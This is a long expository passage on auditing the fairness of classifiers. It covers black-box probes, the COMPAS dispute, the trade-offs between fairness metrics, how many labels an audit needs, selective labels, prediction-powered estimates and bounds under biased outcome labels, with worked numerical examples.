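An auditor outside the company may have to pay for each query or work within a limit. The simplest approach is to submit records of randomly chosen people from each group and compare selection rates, but halving the sampling error takes four times as many queries. The auditor can also try to reconstruct the classifier from its outputs, which owners resist because it amounts to copying their product.

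*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) describes an audit that reveals less of the classifier. The auditor submits one man and one woman, with different records, and learns only the difference between the two decisions: 1 if the classifier selects only the man, −1 if it selects only the woman and 0 if it makes the same decision for both. The average difference over many pairs equals the gap in selection rates, however the men and women are paired. In the running example, pairing the 1,000 men with the 1,000 women gives differences that add up to 500 − 380 = 120, or 0.12 per pair.

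To save queries, the auditor keeps a list of the possible patterns of answers and asks only about pairs on which those patterns still differ. In tests on three public datasets, this method generally estimated the gap more accurately after 1,000 queries than random sampling or reconstruction. Reconstruction, however, was almost exact whenever it identified the classifier. The auditor has to know roughly what kind of classifier the vendor uses, which the vendor may not disclose.

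An owner might also give false answers to hide a gap. Ajarra and Basu's defense is to ask about many similar pairs and take the most common answer. When the owner could falsify up to 40% of answers about a simple classifier trained on the COMPAS data, the defense's average error rose only from 1.9 to 2.1 percentage points. The error of reconstruction rose from zero to 7.4 points, and the owner hid the gap in a fifth of the runs. The defense's guarantee holds only if the owner falsifies fewer than half of the answers. The defense does not protect against an owner who shows the auditor a different classifier from the one in use.

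An audit can go out of date when the owner replaces the classifier. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), the owner announces what kind of model will come next. The auditor uses a sample of the old classifier's decisions to estimate that classifier's selection gap and to find models of the new kind with the same gap. The paper tested this with 1,000 decisions from a simple classifier that the owner planned to replace with a neural network or a random forest (a combination of many decision trees). The estimated gap was off by 2.3 points on the COMPAS data and by 0.8 points on student records.

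The more flexible the new kind of model is, the more decisions the auditor needs. The number needed depends on how many different ways the model can favor one group over another, which is never more than the number of ways it can sort people. For example, a straight-line rule can accept or reject three people who are not in a line in eight ways. If two of them are men and one is a woman, those eight ways produce only five different values for the men's acceptance rate minus the woman's. If a kind of model has unlimited flexibility, no number of decisions is enough.

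Two classifiers can have the same gap between groups but select different people. The employer's next classifier could invite 500 men and 380 women, all of whom the old one rejected, and the impact ratio would still be 0.76. After an update, the auditor should run the same applications through both versions and count the changed decisions in each group.

### Telling a misleading result from a real one

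A large gap in selection rates may reflect a real difference in need. Suppose a city uses a classifier to choose residents for welfare visits during heat waves, and it selects 30% of one ethnic group and 10% of another. If the first group is much older, the gap may be appropriate, because heat is most dangerous to old people. One sign of this is that the gap disappears among residents of the same age. Age is a good basis for comparison because it comes from birth records, which neither the city's staff nor its software influenced. Hospital admissions would be worse, since they also depend on who can get to a doctor. Another sign is that independent figures, such as deaths in past heat waves, differ between the groups in the same direction and by a similar amount. A match in direction alone is not enough. The hospital algorithm selected Black patients at 1.6 times the White rate, but their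 needs called for an even higher rate.

Equal selection rates can hide poor choices, as in case 3, where the classifier picked women at random. An auditor without labels can look for this by comparing selected and rejected applicants separately for each sex. If the selected men have several more years of relevant experience than the rejected men, while selected and rejected women have about the same, the classifier probably uses women's applications differently from men's. This is grounds for suspicion, but experience is only a rough guide to who could do the job, so the auditor needs labels to count the able women whom the classifier rejected.

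## Auditing with recorded outcomes

With labels, an auditor can count the able women whom the classifier rejected. We assume for now that every recorded label is correct, so that Y and Y* agree. The arithmetic is then simple, but it is hard to decide what a gap between groups means and to get enough labels to measure it.

### Computing the rates for each group

The auditor first decides which people to count and how long to wait for their outcomes. Everyone needs the same length of follow-up, because a borrower who took out a loan last month has had little time to default. The auditor then fills in a confusion matrix for each group and computes the group's true and false positive rates, precision and negative predictive value.

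If the system produces a score, the auditor also checks the score's calibration in each group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) does this for the COMPAS risk scores of male and female defendants in Broward County, Florida. Fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 out of 10 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, so a judge who detained everyone with a score of 7 or more would jail some women while releasing men who were about as likely to reoffend.

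If an audit compares false positive rates for burdens and false negative rates for benefits, the rate to compare can differ even between similar risk scores. A high score at a bail hearing is a burden, and according to the online tutorial *Measuring Group Fairness*, people who cannot afford bail are much more likely to plead guilty to something they did not do. But the US federal courts use a risk score called the PCRA to support efforts to reduce reoffending (Chouldechova 2017, *Fair prediction with disparate impact*), so a false negative there may deprive someone of help.

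The relative harm of the two mistakes also implies a threshold. Suppose releasing someone who reoffends is r times as bad as detaining someone who would not. For a defendant with probability q of reoffending, the expected harm is q × r for release and 1 − q for detention, so detention is the better choice when q is above 1 / (1 + r). Chouldechova cites estimates of r from 2.6 to more than 15, which imply thresholds from 28% down to 6% or less. An auditor can ask the owner for its value of r and check whether the threshold in use is consistent with it.

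### The COMPAS dispute of 2016

The dispute began in May 2016, when ProPublica published an article and a note on its methods, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The journalists used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial. They treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending and a new arrest within two years as the label. They found arrests by matching names and dates of birth to court records, and about 4% of a random sample of 400 matches were wrong.

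The table follows from their counts for the two largest groups.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Recorded base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate (score of 5 or more) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| Negative predictive value | 65% | 71% |

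ProPublica emphasized the error rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have scored 5 or more. Among people with a new arrest, White defendants were far more likely to have scored low.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion that the tool was biased. The company relied on precision, which measures what a judge who sees a high score wants to know: how likely that defendant is to reoffend. Precision was similar for both races. ProPublica replied that this was the customers' view, and that the tool looked very different to defendants it had wrongly classified as future criminals.

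Some critics thought the cutoff was too low and suggested 7, but Chouldechova found large differences in error rates at 7 too. The two sides mostly agreed on the counts but disagreed about which ratio to calculate from them.

The counts contained a mistake, though neither side's argument depended on it. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the data included too many people with a new arrest, because the journalists had required two years of follow-up for people without a new arrest but not for people with one. Correcting this lowers the two-year rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%. It barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same label. Precision is calculated across both labels, so it falls from 61% to about 52% when recalculated from the corrected arrest rate and the published error rates for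 all defendants. An auditor whose file has too many or too few positives can therefore trust its error rates, but not its precision, as long as the file is representative of people with each label.

Whether arrests are a good record of offending is a separate question, which the next section takes up.

### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The classifier correctly flags p × TPR × N of them and wrongly flags (1 − p) × FPR × N. Precision, or PPV, fixes the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones at (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and solving for the false positive rate gives the equation that Chouldechova published:

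FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates are proportional to p / (1 − p), where p is the share of each group with the recorded outcome. In Broward County, that ratio was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for White defendants. A tool with a precision of 61% and a true positive rate of 63% for both groups would have had false positive rates of 43% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants. That gap is about three quarters of the one ProPublica reported.

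A classifier that makes no false positives avoids the conflict, even if it has false negatives. If an auditor also requires equal negative predictive values, the classifier must make no mistakes to avoid the conflict.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for the positive members of each group, and the same average score for the negative members of each group. All three can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

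The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 are positive, and likewise for every other score. The scores in a group therefore add up to its number of positives. Let x be the average score of the group's negative members and y the average score of its positive members. Then

x × (1 − p) + y × p = p, which gives x = (1 − y) × p / (1 − p).

If both groups have the same x and y, they must have the same p, unless prediction is perfect, meaning every negative person scores 0 (x = 0) and every positive person scores 1 (y = 1).

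Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only in cases close to one of the two exceptions. The result applies to human judges as well as software. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up.

The gap in error rates can cause harm even though the theorem explains it. Chouldechova considers a court that gives a longer penalty to everyone with a high score. One group's average penalty then exceeds the other's by the difference between the long and short penalties, multiplied by the difference in the share of each group with high scores. If people with high scores served 12 months and everyone else served none, Black defendants in the Broward data who had no new arrest would have served about two and a half months more on average than White defendants who had no new arrest.

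### Different error rates under one threshold

Even without equal precision, error rates usually differ when the owner applies the same threshold to groups with different distributions of risk. They would usually differ between such groups even if a court knew every defendant's exact probability of reoffending and detained everyone above 50%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk | 500 | 200 |
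| People with a 20% risk | 500 | 800 |
| Base rate | 40% | 28% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 300 of 400 (75%) | 120 of 280 (43%) |
| False positive rate | 200 of 600 (33%) | 80 of 720 (11%) |

The court treats any two people with the same risk alike, but the false positive rate is three times as high in group 1. False positive rates can differ even when base rates are equal. A third group of 1,000 people who all have a 40% risk has the same base rate as group 1, but the court detains none of them, so its false positive rate is zero. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) makes the same point with two hypothetical populations of equal average risk.

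Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*. A fair decision-maker applies the same standard to people near the threshold, but error rates also depend on how many people are far from it.

Precision has the same weakness. A common test for discrimination in lending compares how often approved borrowers repay. If minority borrowers repay more often, the lender may have held them to a higher standard. But repayment rates can also differ when the lender holds everyone to the same standard. Suppose it approves everyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. If half of one group's approved borrowers have an 85% chance and half have a 95% chance, 90% will repay. If nine tenths of another group's approved borrowers have an 85% chance and the rest have a 95% chance, only 86% will. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016)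 found in 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina that such differences in risk can make the test misleading in practice. It proposes a test that estimates each group's threshold and distribution of risk together.

Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that differences in error rates reflect the groups' risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions. They estimated each Broward defendant's risk of a new arrest for a violent offense and assumed that the best detention threshold was 25%, which means detaining four people to prevent one violent crime. Equalizing the false positive rates would require a threshold of 17% for White defendants and 31% for Black defendants. Some low-risk White defendants would be jailed while higher-risk Black defendants went free, and the victims of violent crime often belong to the offender's own community.

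The researchers also reject the idea that a high false positive rate shows that the tool has worse information about a group. A standard measure of predictive power is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. This measure was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for White defendants. When the researchers deliberately blurred the scores of Black defendants, their false positive rate fell, but it matched the rate for White defendants only when the measure had dropped to 0.57, barely better than the 0.5 of random guessing. The false positive rate can also fall because a group is treated worse. If police start arresting many low-risk Black people for minor drug offenses and courts release them before trial, these people add to the denominator of the rate but not the numerator.

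This argument assumes that the risk estimates are accurate and that a mistake does the same harm whoever suffers it. A score can be calibrated without being accurate, like the one that gave every man 61 and every woman 59. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that deliberately uses such a crude score, based only on zip code and not on income or credit history. If Black and White applicants in the same zip code default equally often, the score is calibrated, but the bank can use it to refuse reliable Black borrowers who live in areas with many defaults.

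An auditor who finds a gap in error rates should look at the thresholds, the distribution of scores in each group and the information the score ignores. The audit should report the gap even if a single threshold and accurate scores explain it, because the people wrongly detained are harmed either way.

### How many labels an audit needs

An auditor who wants to detect a gap has to decide how large a gap matters and how often the audit may miss it. A common choice is 80% *power*, meaning that the audit will detect a gap of the chosen size 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap. For two groups with rates r₁ and r₂, the number of people needed in each group is about

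(1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²,

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. For rates of 50% and 40%, this is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 people.

Only people who count toward a metric's rate can be used to estimate it, so some metrics require a much larger audit sample than others. The table assumes that one person in ten is positive.

| Metric | Who counts | What the auditor needs in each group |
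|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Everyone | 385 decisions and no labels |
| Precision | People selected | Labels for 385 selected people |
| False positive rate | People with a negative label | Labels for about 430 people |
| True positive rate | People with a positive label | Labels for about 3,850 people |

The number of labels needed rises quickly as the gap shrinks. Detecting a difference between true positive rates of 45% and 50% takes about 1,560 positives per group, or 15,600 labeled people. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) reports that labeling one hospital discharge summary can take up to ten minutes. At that speed, labeling 3,850 summaries for each of two groups would take nearly 1,300 hours.

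Few audits have that many labels for small groups, so the auditor should publish an interval for every rate. The auditor can compute these intervals with the *bootstrap*, drawing a new sample of the same size from the data, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recomputing the rate. The auditor repeats this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *Measuring Group Fairness* applies the bootstrap to the COMPAS data, which include only 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants. The selection rate for Native American defendants was 73%, with an interval from 49% to 100%. Merging small groups narrows the intervals, but makes sense only if the groups face similar kinds of discrimination.

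Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive, a limit that *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates for different group sizes and overall rates. For example, if a system rejects 80% of people overall, it would reject all 13 members of a fairly treated group about 5.5% of the time, so even rejecting all 13 is not quite significant at the usual 5% level.

An audit verdict near the pass mark can change for trivial reasons. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran audits of the same models after changing only numerical settings of the computation. The pass mark was a gap of 5 percentage points. Six of the 17 verdicts whose 95% interval contained the pass mark changed, and none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did. The study computed error rates only for groups with at least 30 positives and 30 negatives, but rates for groups that small are still imprecise.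 In a diabetes dataset, it compared true positive rates by race for groups with 43 and 31 readmissions to hospital. If both rates were about 50%, the margin of error on the gap would be about plus or minus 23 points. The readmissions also came from only 38 and 24 patients. An auditor should resample patients instead of hospital visits, because visits by the same patient are not independent.

### Outcomes that exist only for some people

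Some outcomes are recorded only for people who received a particular decision, such as a lender's approved applicants. More data does not solve this problem of *selective labels*, which also arises at bail hearings and in welfare offices that recheck only some applications. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports research showing that tests of credit algorithms on approved applicants misrepresent the algorithms' accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

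Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 540 of them repay. Nobody knows how many of the 400 refused applicants, m, would have repaid. The true positive rate is 540 / (540 + m), which is 100% if m is 0 and 57% if m is 400. The false positive rate is 60 / (460 − m), which is 13% if m is 0 and 100% if m is 400.

| Metric | Whose outcomes the auditor needs | Value for this lender |
|---|---|---|
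| Selection rate | Nobody's | 60% |
| Precision | Approved applicants' | 90% |
| Negative predictive value | Refused applicants' | 0% to 100% |
| True positive rate | Everyone's | 57% to 100% |
| False positive rate | Everyone's | 13% to 100% |
| Base rate | Everyone's | 54% to 94% |

An auditor who ignored the refused applicants would find that the true positive rate and the false positive rate are both 100%, because everyone left in the file got a loan.

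A court that detains the people whom a bail tool flags sees outcomes only for the people whom the tool did not flag, so an auditor can compute the tool's negative predictive value but not its precision. In lending, an auditor can compute precision, but only for the system that made the decisions. A proposed replacement would approve some people whom the old system refused, and the lender has no repayment outcomes for them.

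The bounds are often too wide to compare groups. If the lender approved 300 of 1,000 applicants from a second group and 270 repaid, that group's true positive rate could be anywhere from 28% to 100%. Precision is 90% for both groups, but the ranges for their true positive rates overlap, so the auditor cannot tell which group has the lower rate.

Assumptions can narrow the ranges. In the first group, if refused applicants are no more likely to repay than approved ones, m is at most 360, so the true positive rate is at least 60%. If at least half of the refused applicants would repay, the rate is at most 73%. The auditor should state both assumptions, because each bound depends on one of them.

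An audit can reach some conclusions without assuming anything about how the lender chose applicants. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, measure fairness by the gap in selection rates and accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group. A system is efficient if no alternative improves one of these measures without worsening another. They give a criterion for whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make the current system efficient. If none would, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups without widening the selection gap, whatever the missing outcomes are. This matters in US employment law, where a justified practice can still be illegal if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer equally well.

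### Finding out about the people refused

The most reliable remedy is to approve some refused applicants at random. Suppose the lender approves 100 of the 400, and 60 repay. The auditor can then estimate that 240 of the 400 would have repaid, so the true positive rate is about 540 / 780, or 69%, with an interval of about 66% to 73%. The lender loses money on the 40 defaults, and defaulting harms the borrowers too. Approving only people who narrowly missed the threshold costs less, but the results do not apply to people far below it.

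Differences between human decision-makers can provide similar information at no extra cost. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed such a method for bail decisions in 2017. Suppose a bank assigns 1,000 applicants at random to each of two loan officers. The strict one approves 600, of whom 540 repay, and the lenient one approves 900, of whom 750 repay. Between 750 and 850 of the lenient officer's applicants would repay if approved. Because the assignment was random, the range should be about the same for the strict officer's applicants, so the strict officer's true positive rate is between 64% and 72%. A fairness audit has to repeat the calculation for each group, since an officer who is lenient with men may be strict with women.

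An auditor with neither source can try to correct for selection using the recorded facts. Suppose 200 applicants look alike in the file, and the lender approved 50, of whom 40 repaid. The auditor counts each approved applicant as four and estimates that 160 of the 200 would repay. This is called *inverse probability weighting* because each weight is one divided by the chance of approval. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* describes a related approach that uses a model to predict the missing outcomes.

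Weighting works only if approval was unrelated to repayment among applicants with similar files. If the loan officer chose the 50 because they seemed reliable in person, the other 150 would probably repay less often. Every kind of applicant must also have had some chance of approval. If a lender's software refuses everyone who scores below 60, no approved applicants can represent that group.

Labeled data can be unrepresentative in other ways, such as when a hospital group has labels mainly from its city hospitals. De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues point out in *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?* (2025) that the resulting errors do not shrink as the dataset grows. Their correction needs a representative sample without labels. It assumes that positive and negative cases each consist of several types, and that the labeled data contain the right types in the wrong proportions. Suppose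 good borrowers are half salaried and half self-employed, and a lender approves 80% of the salaried ones and 40% of the self-employed. The true positive rate is 60%, but if 90% of the good borrowers in the labeled data are salaried, the measured rate will be 76%. The method estimates the correct proportions and reweights the labels to match. No method can correct for arbitrary distortion, so the auditor has to justify the assumption it uses.

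### Estimating metrics from a few labels

When labels are expensive but obtainable, the auditor can label a random sample and use the unlabeled records to make the estimates more precise. This works because the metrics are built from averages. The true positive rate, for instance, is the share of a group that is both selected and positive, divided by the share that is positive.

*Prediction-powered inference* estimates such averages with the help of machine-made labels. Suppose a language model reads 10,000 applications from women and marks 30% as qualified. Recruiters, whose marks we assume are correct, read a random sample of 400 others and mark 26% as qualified. The model marks 32% of the same 400, which is 6 points too high, so subtracting 6 points from 30% gives a corrected estimate of 24% for women. If the same procedure estimates that 18% of the women are both qualified and invited,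 the estimated true positive rate is 18 / 24, or 75%.

The estimate has no systematic error, however biased the model is, but its precision depends on the model's quality. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the variance. In the example, if the model and the recruiters disagree on 10% of applications, the margin of error for the share of qualified women is about 3 points, compared with 4 points using only the recruiters' 400 labels. If they disagree on 20%, the margin is slightly wider than without the model. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that each extra machine label reduces the variance without adding bias. But once there are thousands of machine labels, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small human sample.

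The auditor should compute the correction separately for each group. If the model overrates men by 6 points and women by 1, a shared correction would leave part of that difference in the audit's results.

Gao and Gronsbell use the classifier's scores, which are available for everyone. Within each group, they fit a model on the labeled records to predict how likely a person is to be positive, given the score, the decision and any other useful facts. They apply this model to the unlabeled records and average the predicted probabilities in place of labels. Including the score and the decision keeps the estimates reliable in large samples even if the model has the wrong form. An older method, beta calibration, lacks this protection and can give precise but wrong estimates.

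In two audits, of health records and of medical images, the method cut the variance by about half, which is equivalent to doubling the number of labels. An audit that needed 3,850 labeled people per group would then need about 1,900. But the method requires the auditor to choose the labeled people at random, so a lender's repayment records do not qualify, because the lender chose whom to approve.

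## When the recorded outcomes are wrong

The rates in the last section are correct only if the labels are correct. If recruiters overlook able women, or police fail to catch some people who reoffend, the auditor puts people in the wrong cells of the confusion matrix. The harm depends mostly on whether the label errors are related to the classifier's decisions.

### Errors unrelated to the decision

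Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women could do a job. For each sex, a classifier invites 400 of the 500 who could do it and 100 of the 500 who could not. Recruiters judge every man correctly but overlook 40% of the able women. The classifier invites the overlooked women at the same rate as the other able women.

| | Women, true outcome (same as men) | Women, recorded label |
|---|---|---|
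| Positives | 500, of whom 400 invited | 300, of whom 240 invited |
| Negatives | 500, of whom 100 invited | 700, of whom 260 invited |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 37% |
| Precision | 80% | 48% |

In the general formulas, p is the group's true base rate and δ is the share of its truly positive members who have a negative label.

- The selection rate does not change.
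- The true positive rate does not change, because the remaining recorded positives are a random sample of the true ones.
- Precision is multiplied by (1 − δ), because the classifier selects the same people but the labels confirm fewer of them.
- The recorded negatives now include the overlooked positives, a share δ × p of the group, whom the classifier selects at the true positive rate. So

recorded FPR = [FPR × (1 − p) + δ × p × TPR] / [(1 − p) + δ × p].

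Suppose half of a group has the outcome (p = 0.5), and a classifier flags 80% of those people (TPR = 0.8) and 20% of the others (FPR = 0.2). If the records miss 40% of the outcomes (δ = 0.4), regardless of whether the person was flagged, the false positive rate computed from the records is (0.10 + 0.16) / 0.70 = 0.37, compared with a true rate of 0.2. Precision computed from the records is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, compared with a true precision of 0.8.

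An auditor who trusted the labels would conclude that the classifier favors women, because it seems to invite unqualified women almost twice as often as unqualified men. Raising the threshold for women to correct this apparent bias would penalize the group the recruiters had already wronged.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derive equivalent formulas and extend them to scores. At every score, the recorded share of positives is (1 − δ) times the true share. If 70% of the women who score 70 are able, the recorded share will be 42%, and a calibrated score will appear to overrate women. The score will also seem worse at ranking women. If it ranks a random able woman above a random unable one 80% of the time, the recorded figure will be 71%, because some of the women recorded as unqualified are able.

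Errors in the other direction have the opposite effect. Suppose the recruiters mark 20% of the unable men as qualified, whatever the classifier decided. Of the 600 men now recorded as qualified, 420 have invitations, so the recorded true positive rate falls to 70%. The false positive rate stays at 20%. An auditor who knows the direction of the errors, and that they are unrelated to the decisions, therefore knows which of the two rates to trust.

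### Errors that the classifier repeats

Errors in the recorded outcomes are often related to the classifier's decisions when it learned from the same kind of label, because it will tend to reject the women whom the recruiters overlooked.

The employer's original file could hide such a problem. It showed invitations for 240 of the 300 women marked as qualified and 140 of the 700 others, so both error rates matched the men's. Suppose that 200 of those 700 women could do the job and that the classifier invited only 40 of them. It would then have invited 280 of the 500 women who could do the job, a true positive rate of 56%, compared with 80% for men. The classifier would therefore fail equalized odds by 24 points, although it passes on the recorded outcomes.

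In general,

true TPR = (1 − δ) × recorded TPR + δ × (share of the overlooked positives whom the classifier selected).

Here the true rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The recorded rate is correct only if the classifier selects overlooked and recognized positives equally often. If it selects no overlooked positives, as in case 1, the true rate is (1 − δ) times the recorded rate.

Labels made by software can contain the same errors as the system under audit. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) audited a model that outlines vertebrae and discs in neck scans. Radiologists had reviewed the outlines for about 40% of the scans in the dataset, and a model trained on those had drawn the rest. For 76 test scans with reviewed outlines, the researchers scored the same predictions twice, once against those outlines and once against outlines from a second model trained on reviewed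 scans. The average overlap, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.90 with the reviewed outlines and 0.97 with the second model's.

Changing the labels also changed the fairness result. None of 63 tests for differences by sex, race or age was significant with the reviewed outlines, but 11 were significant with the machine-made ones, all for age. The age gap shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6, but scores within each age group varied only a quarter as much, so the tests could detect a difference too small to matter to patients. Juni and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the size of a gap as well as its significance. They also advise being suspicious of labels that match a system's output much more closely than experts do.

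### Bounds on the true rates

An auditor rarely knows whether the classifier selected the overlooked positives, but can calculate the best and worst cases. Fogliato and colleagues do this for errors in one direction, assuming that some true positives have negative labels and that every recorded positive is correct. In terms of the recorded counts, with H for the number of overlooked positives in a group:

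| Rate | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN + H) | (TP + H) / (TP + FN + H) |
| False positive rate | (FP − H) / (FP + TN − H) | FP / (FP + TN − H) |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | (TP + H) / (TP + FP) |

The true positive rate is lowest if the classifier rejected all H people and highest if it selected them all. The false positive rate and precision also take their lowest and highest values in these two cases. The formulas require H to be no larger than either FP or TN, because each cell must contain enough people to relabel.

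If the recruiters overlooked 100 able women in the employer's file, the women's true positive rate is between 60% and 85%, their false positive rate between 7% and 23%, and their precision between 63% and 89%. The men's figures are 80%, 20% and 80%. Equal error rates in the file are therefore consistent with either a large disadvantage or a small advantage for able women.

The extremes are unlikely, but the recorded data alone cannot rule them out. When Fogliato and colleagues simulated cases in which the chance of getting caught rose or fell steadily with a person's risk, the hidden offenders never all fell on one side of the threshold.

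### Arrests and offending

ProPublica and Northpointe, in their dispute over the COMPAS risk scores, both used a new arrest as the label. A court wants to know whether the defendant will commit another crime, but police do not arrest everyone who does. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offenses. The limited evidence on violent crime suggests that differences in policing matter much less there.

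They therefore asked how COMPAS would look if some White defendants had reoffended without being arrested. For simplicity, they assumed that nobody was wrongly arrested and that every Black defendant who reoffended was arrested. The number of White defendants who reoffended without an arrest can also be read as the excess over any Black defendants who did the same.

The recorded rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. If another 12% of the White defendants had reoffended without being arrested, the rates would be equal. Defenders of COMPAS often argued that its error rates differed only because the base rates did. If so, the gaps in error rates should disappear when both groups reoffend at the same rate.

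The last two columns below apply the formulas to ProPublica's counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants, as recorded | White defendants, equal offending, possible range | White defendants, equal offending, if police missed reoffenders regardless of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 5% to 29% | 16% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 37% to 60% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% | 59% to 94% | 77% |

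Neither gap in error rates can close, no matter which White defendants were the hidden reoffenders, and in most of the possible cases the gaps are larger than ProPublica reported. The precision that Northpointe relied on may also be unequal. If it is 77% for White defendants and 63% for Black defendants, White defendants had to be more dangerous to get a high score. These figures are affected by the mistake in ProPublica's follow-up periods.

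Fogliato and colleagues also prove that no number of hidden White reoffenders can narrow both gaps. Moving them from the recorded negatives to the positives lowers the White false positive rate if more than 23% of them had high scores, which widens the false positive gap. It raises the White false negative rate if fewer than 52% of them had high scores, which widens the false negative gap. Any percentage is above 23 or below 52, so at least one gap widens.

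Calibration is more fragile. A standard statistical test finds no racial difference in rearrest among defendants with the same COMPAS score. But the score would fail the same test for reoffending if 20 White defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended without being rearrested. If these hidden reoffenders can number at most a tenth of the recorded ones at each score, it takes 30, with scores from 6 to 8. These are worst cases, but they show that passing the test can depend on the recorded outcomes of less than 2% of the White defendants.

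Hidden offending can also mean that a score that fails an audit against recorded arrests would pass one against actual offending. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission reported that its risk tool overestimated the risk for White offenders. Fogliato and colleagues did not have the tool, so they trained their own model on the commission's records of people sentenced from 2004 to 2006, and it had the same problem. Police had rearrested 13,552 of the 31,607 White offenders in their test. If another 1,001 had reoffended without an arrest, the model's score could be calibrated for offending. That would mean police had missed only 6.9% of White reoffenders, beyond any they missed among Black reoffenders. If hidden reoffenders made up more than about 13% of all White offenders, the score might even underestimate White offenders' risk.

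Adjusting the score to match arrests would make White offenders look less risky and so widen the racial difference in outcomes. If the original discrepancy came from policing, the commission would be wrong to make this adjustment.

It would help to know how many reoffenders the police miss, and Fogliato and colleagues tried to estimate this from the COMPAS data. They assumed that police miss a fixed share of reoffenders in each race and that some types of defendant are certain to reoffend. Under these assumptions, the highest predicted chance of arrest in a group equals the share of its reoffenders whom police catch. Using four kinds of model, they estimated that police miss 12% to 18% of White reoffenders and 7% to 12% of Black reoffenders. The estimates varied by 5 to 11 percentage points when they split the data differently, and they doubt that the assumptions hold. Surveys of self-reported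 offending or studies of wrongful arrests would be a better basis for a plausible range.

### Changing the assumptions

Deriving new formulas for every kind of label error would be slow, so Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) automate the work in *The Fragility of Fairness*. The auditor draws a diagram of which variables influence which, sets a maximum share of wrong labels and adds any other assumptions. The software then searches for the lowest and highest values of a metric that fit both the data and the assumptions.

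They tested the software by repeating the COMPAS analysis on a classifier trained on the same data. Under the original assumptions, the software gave the same bounds as the formulas. They then assumed that, within each race, hidden reoffending was unrelated to the classifier's decision. The auditor could then know the false negative rate exactly, as in the first example above, and the ranges for the false positive rate and precision narrowed. When they assumed that the errors came from false convictions instead of missed crimes, the bounds changed shape, and the auditor could know the false positive rate exactly instead of the false negative rate.

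The narrower bounds come from the assumption, not from new data. Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption can give an auditor a false sense of security, and recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible. Adding assumptions one at a time shows which ones the conclusion depends on.

They also ran the analysis on 14 datasets common in fairness research, with three kinds of classifier trained to satisfy six criteria. Demographic parity was the least sensitive to faulty data. Gaps in error rates were more sensitive, and equalized odds more sensitive still, because the researchers measured it as the larger of the two error-rate gaps. Predictive parity was usually the most fragile. One reason is that a classifier may select few people, so a few wrong labels can change its precision a lot. If it selects 5% of a group, and those selected include positives that the labels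 miss, amounting to 2% of the group, precision is 40 points higher than the labels suggest. The order varied, however. In the German credit data, for example, false negative rates and negative predictive values were among the most fragile.

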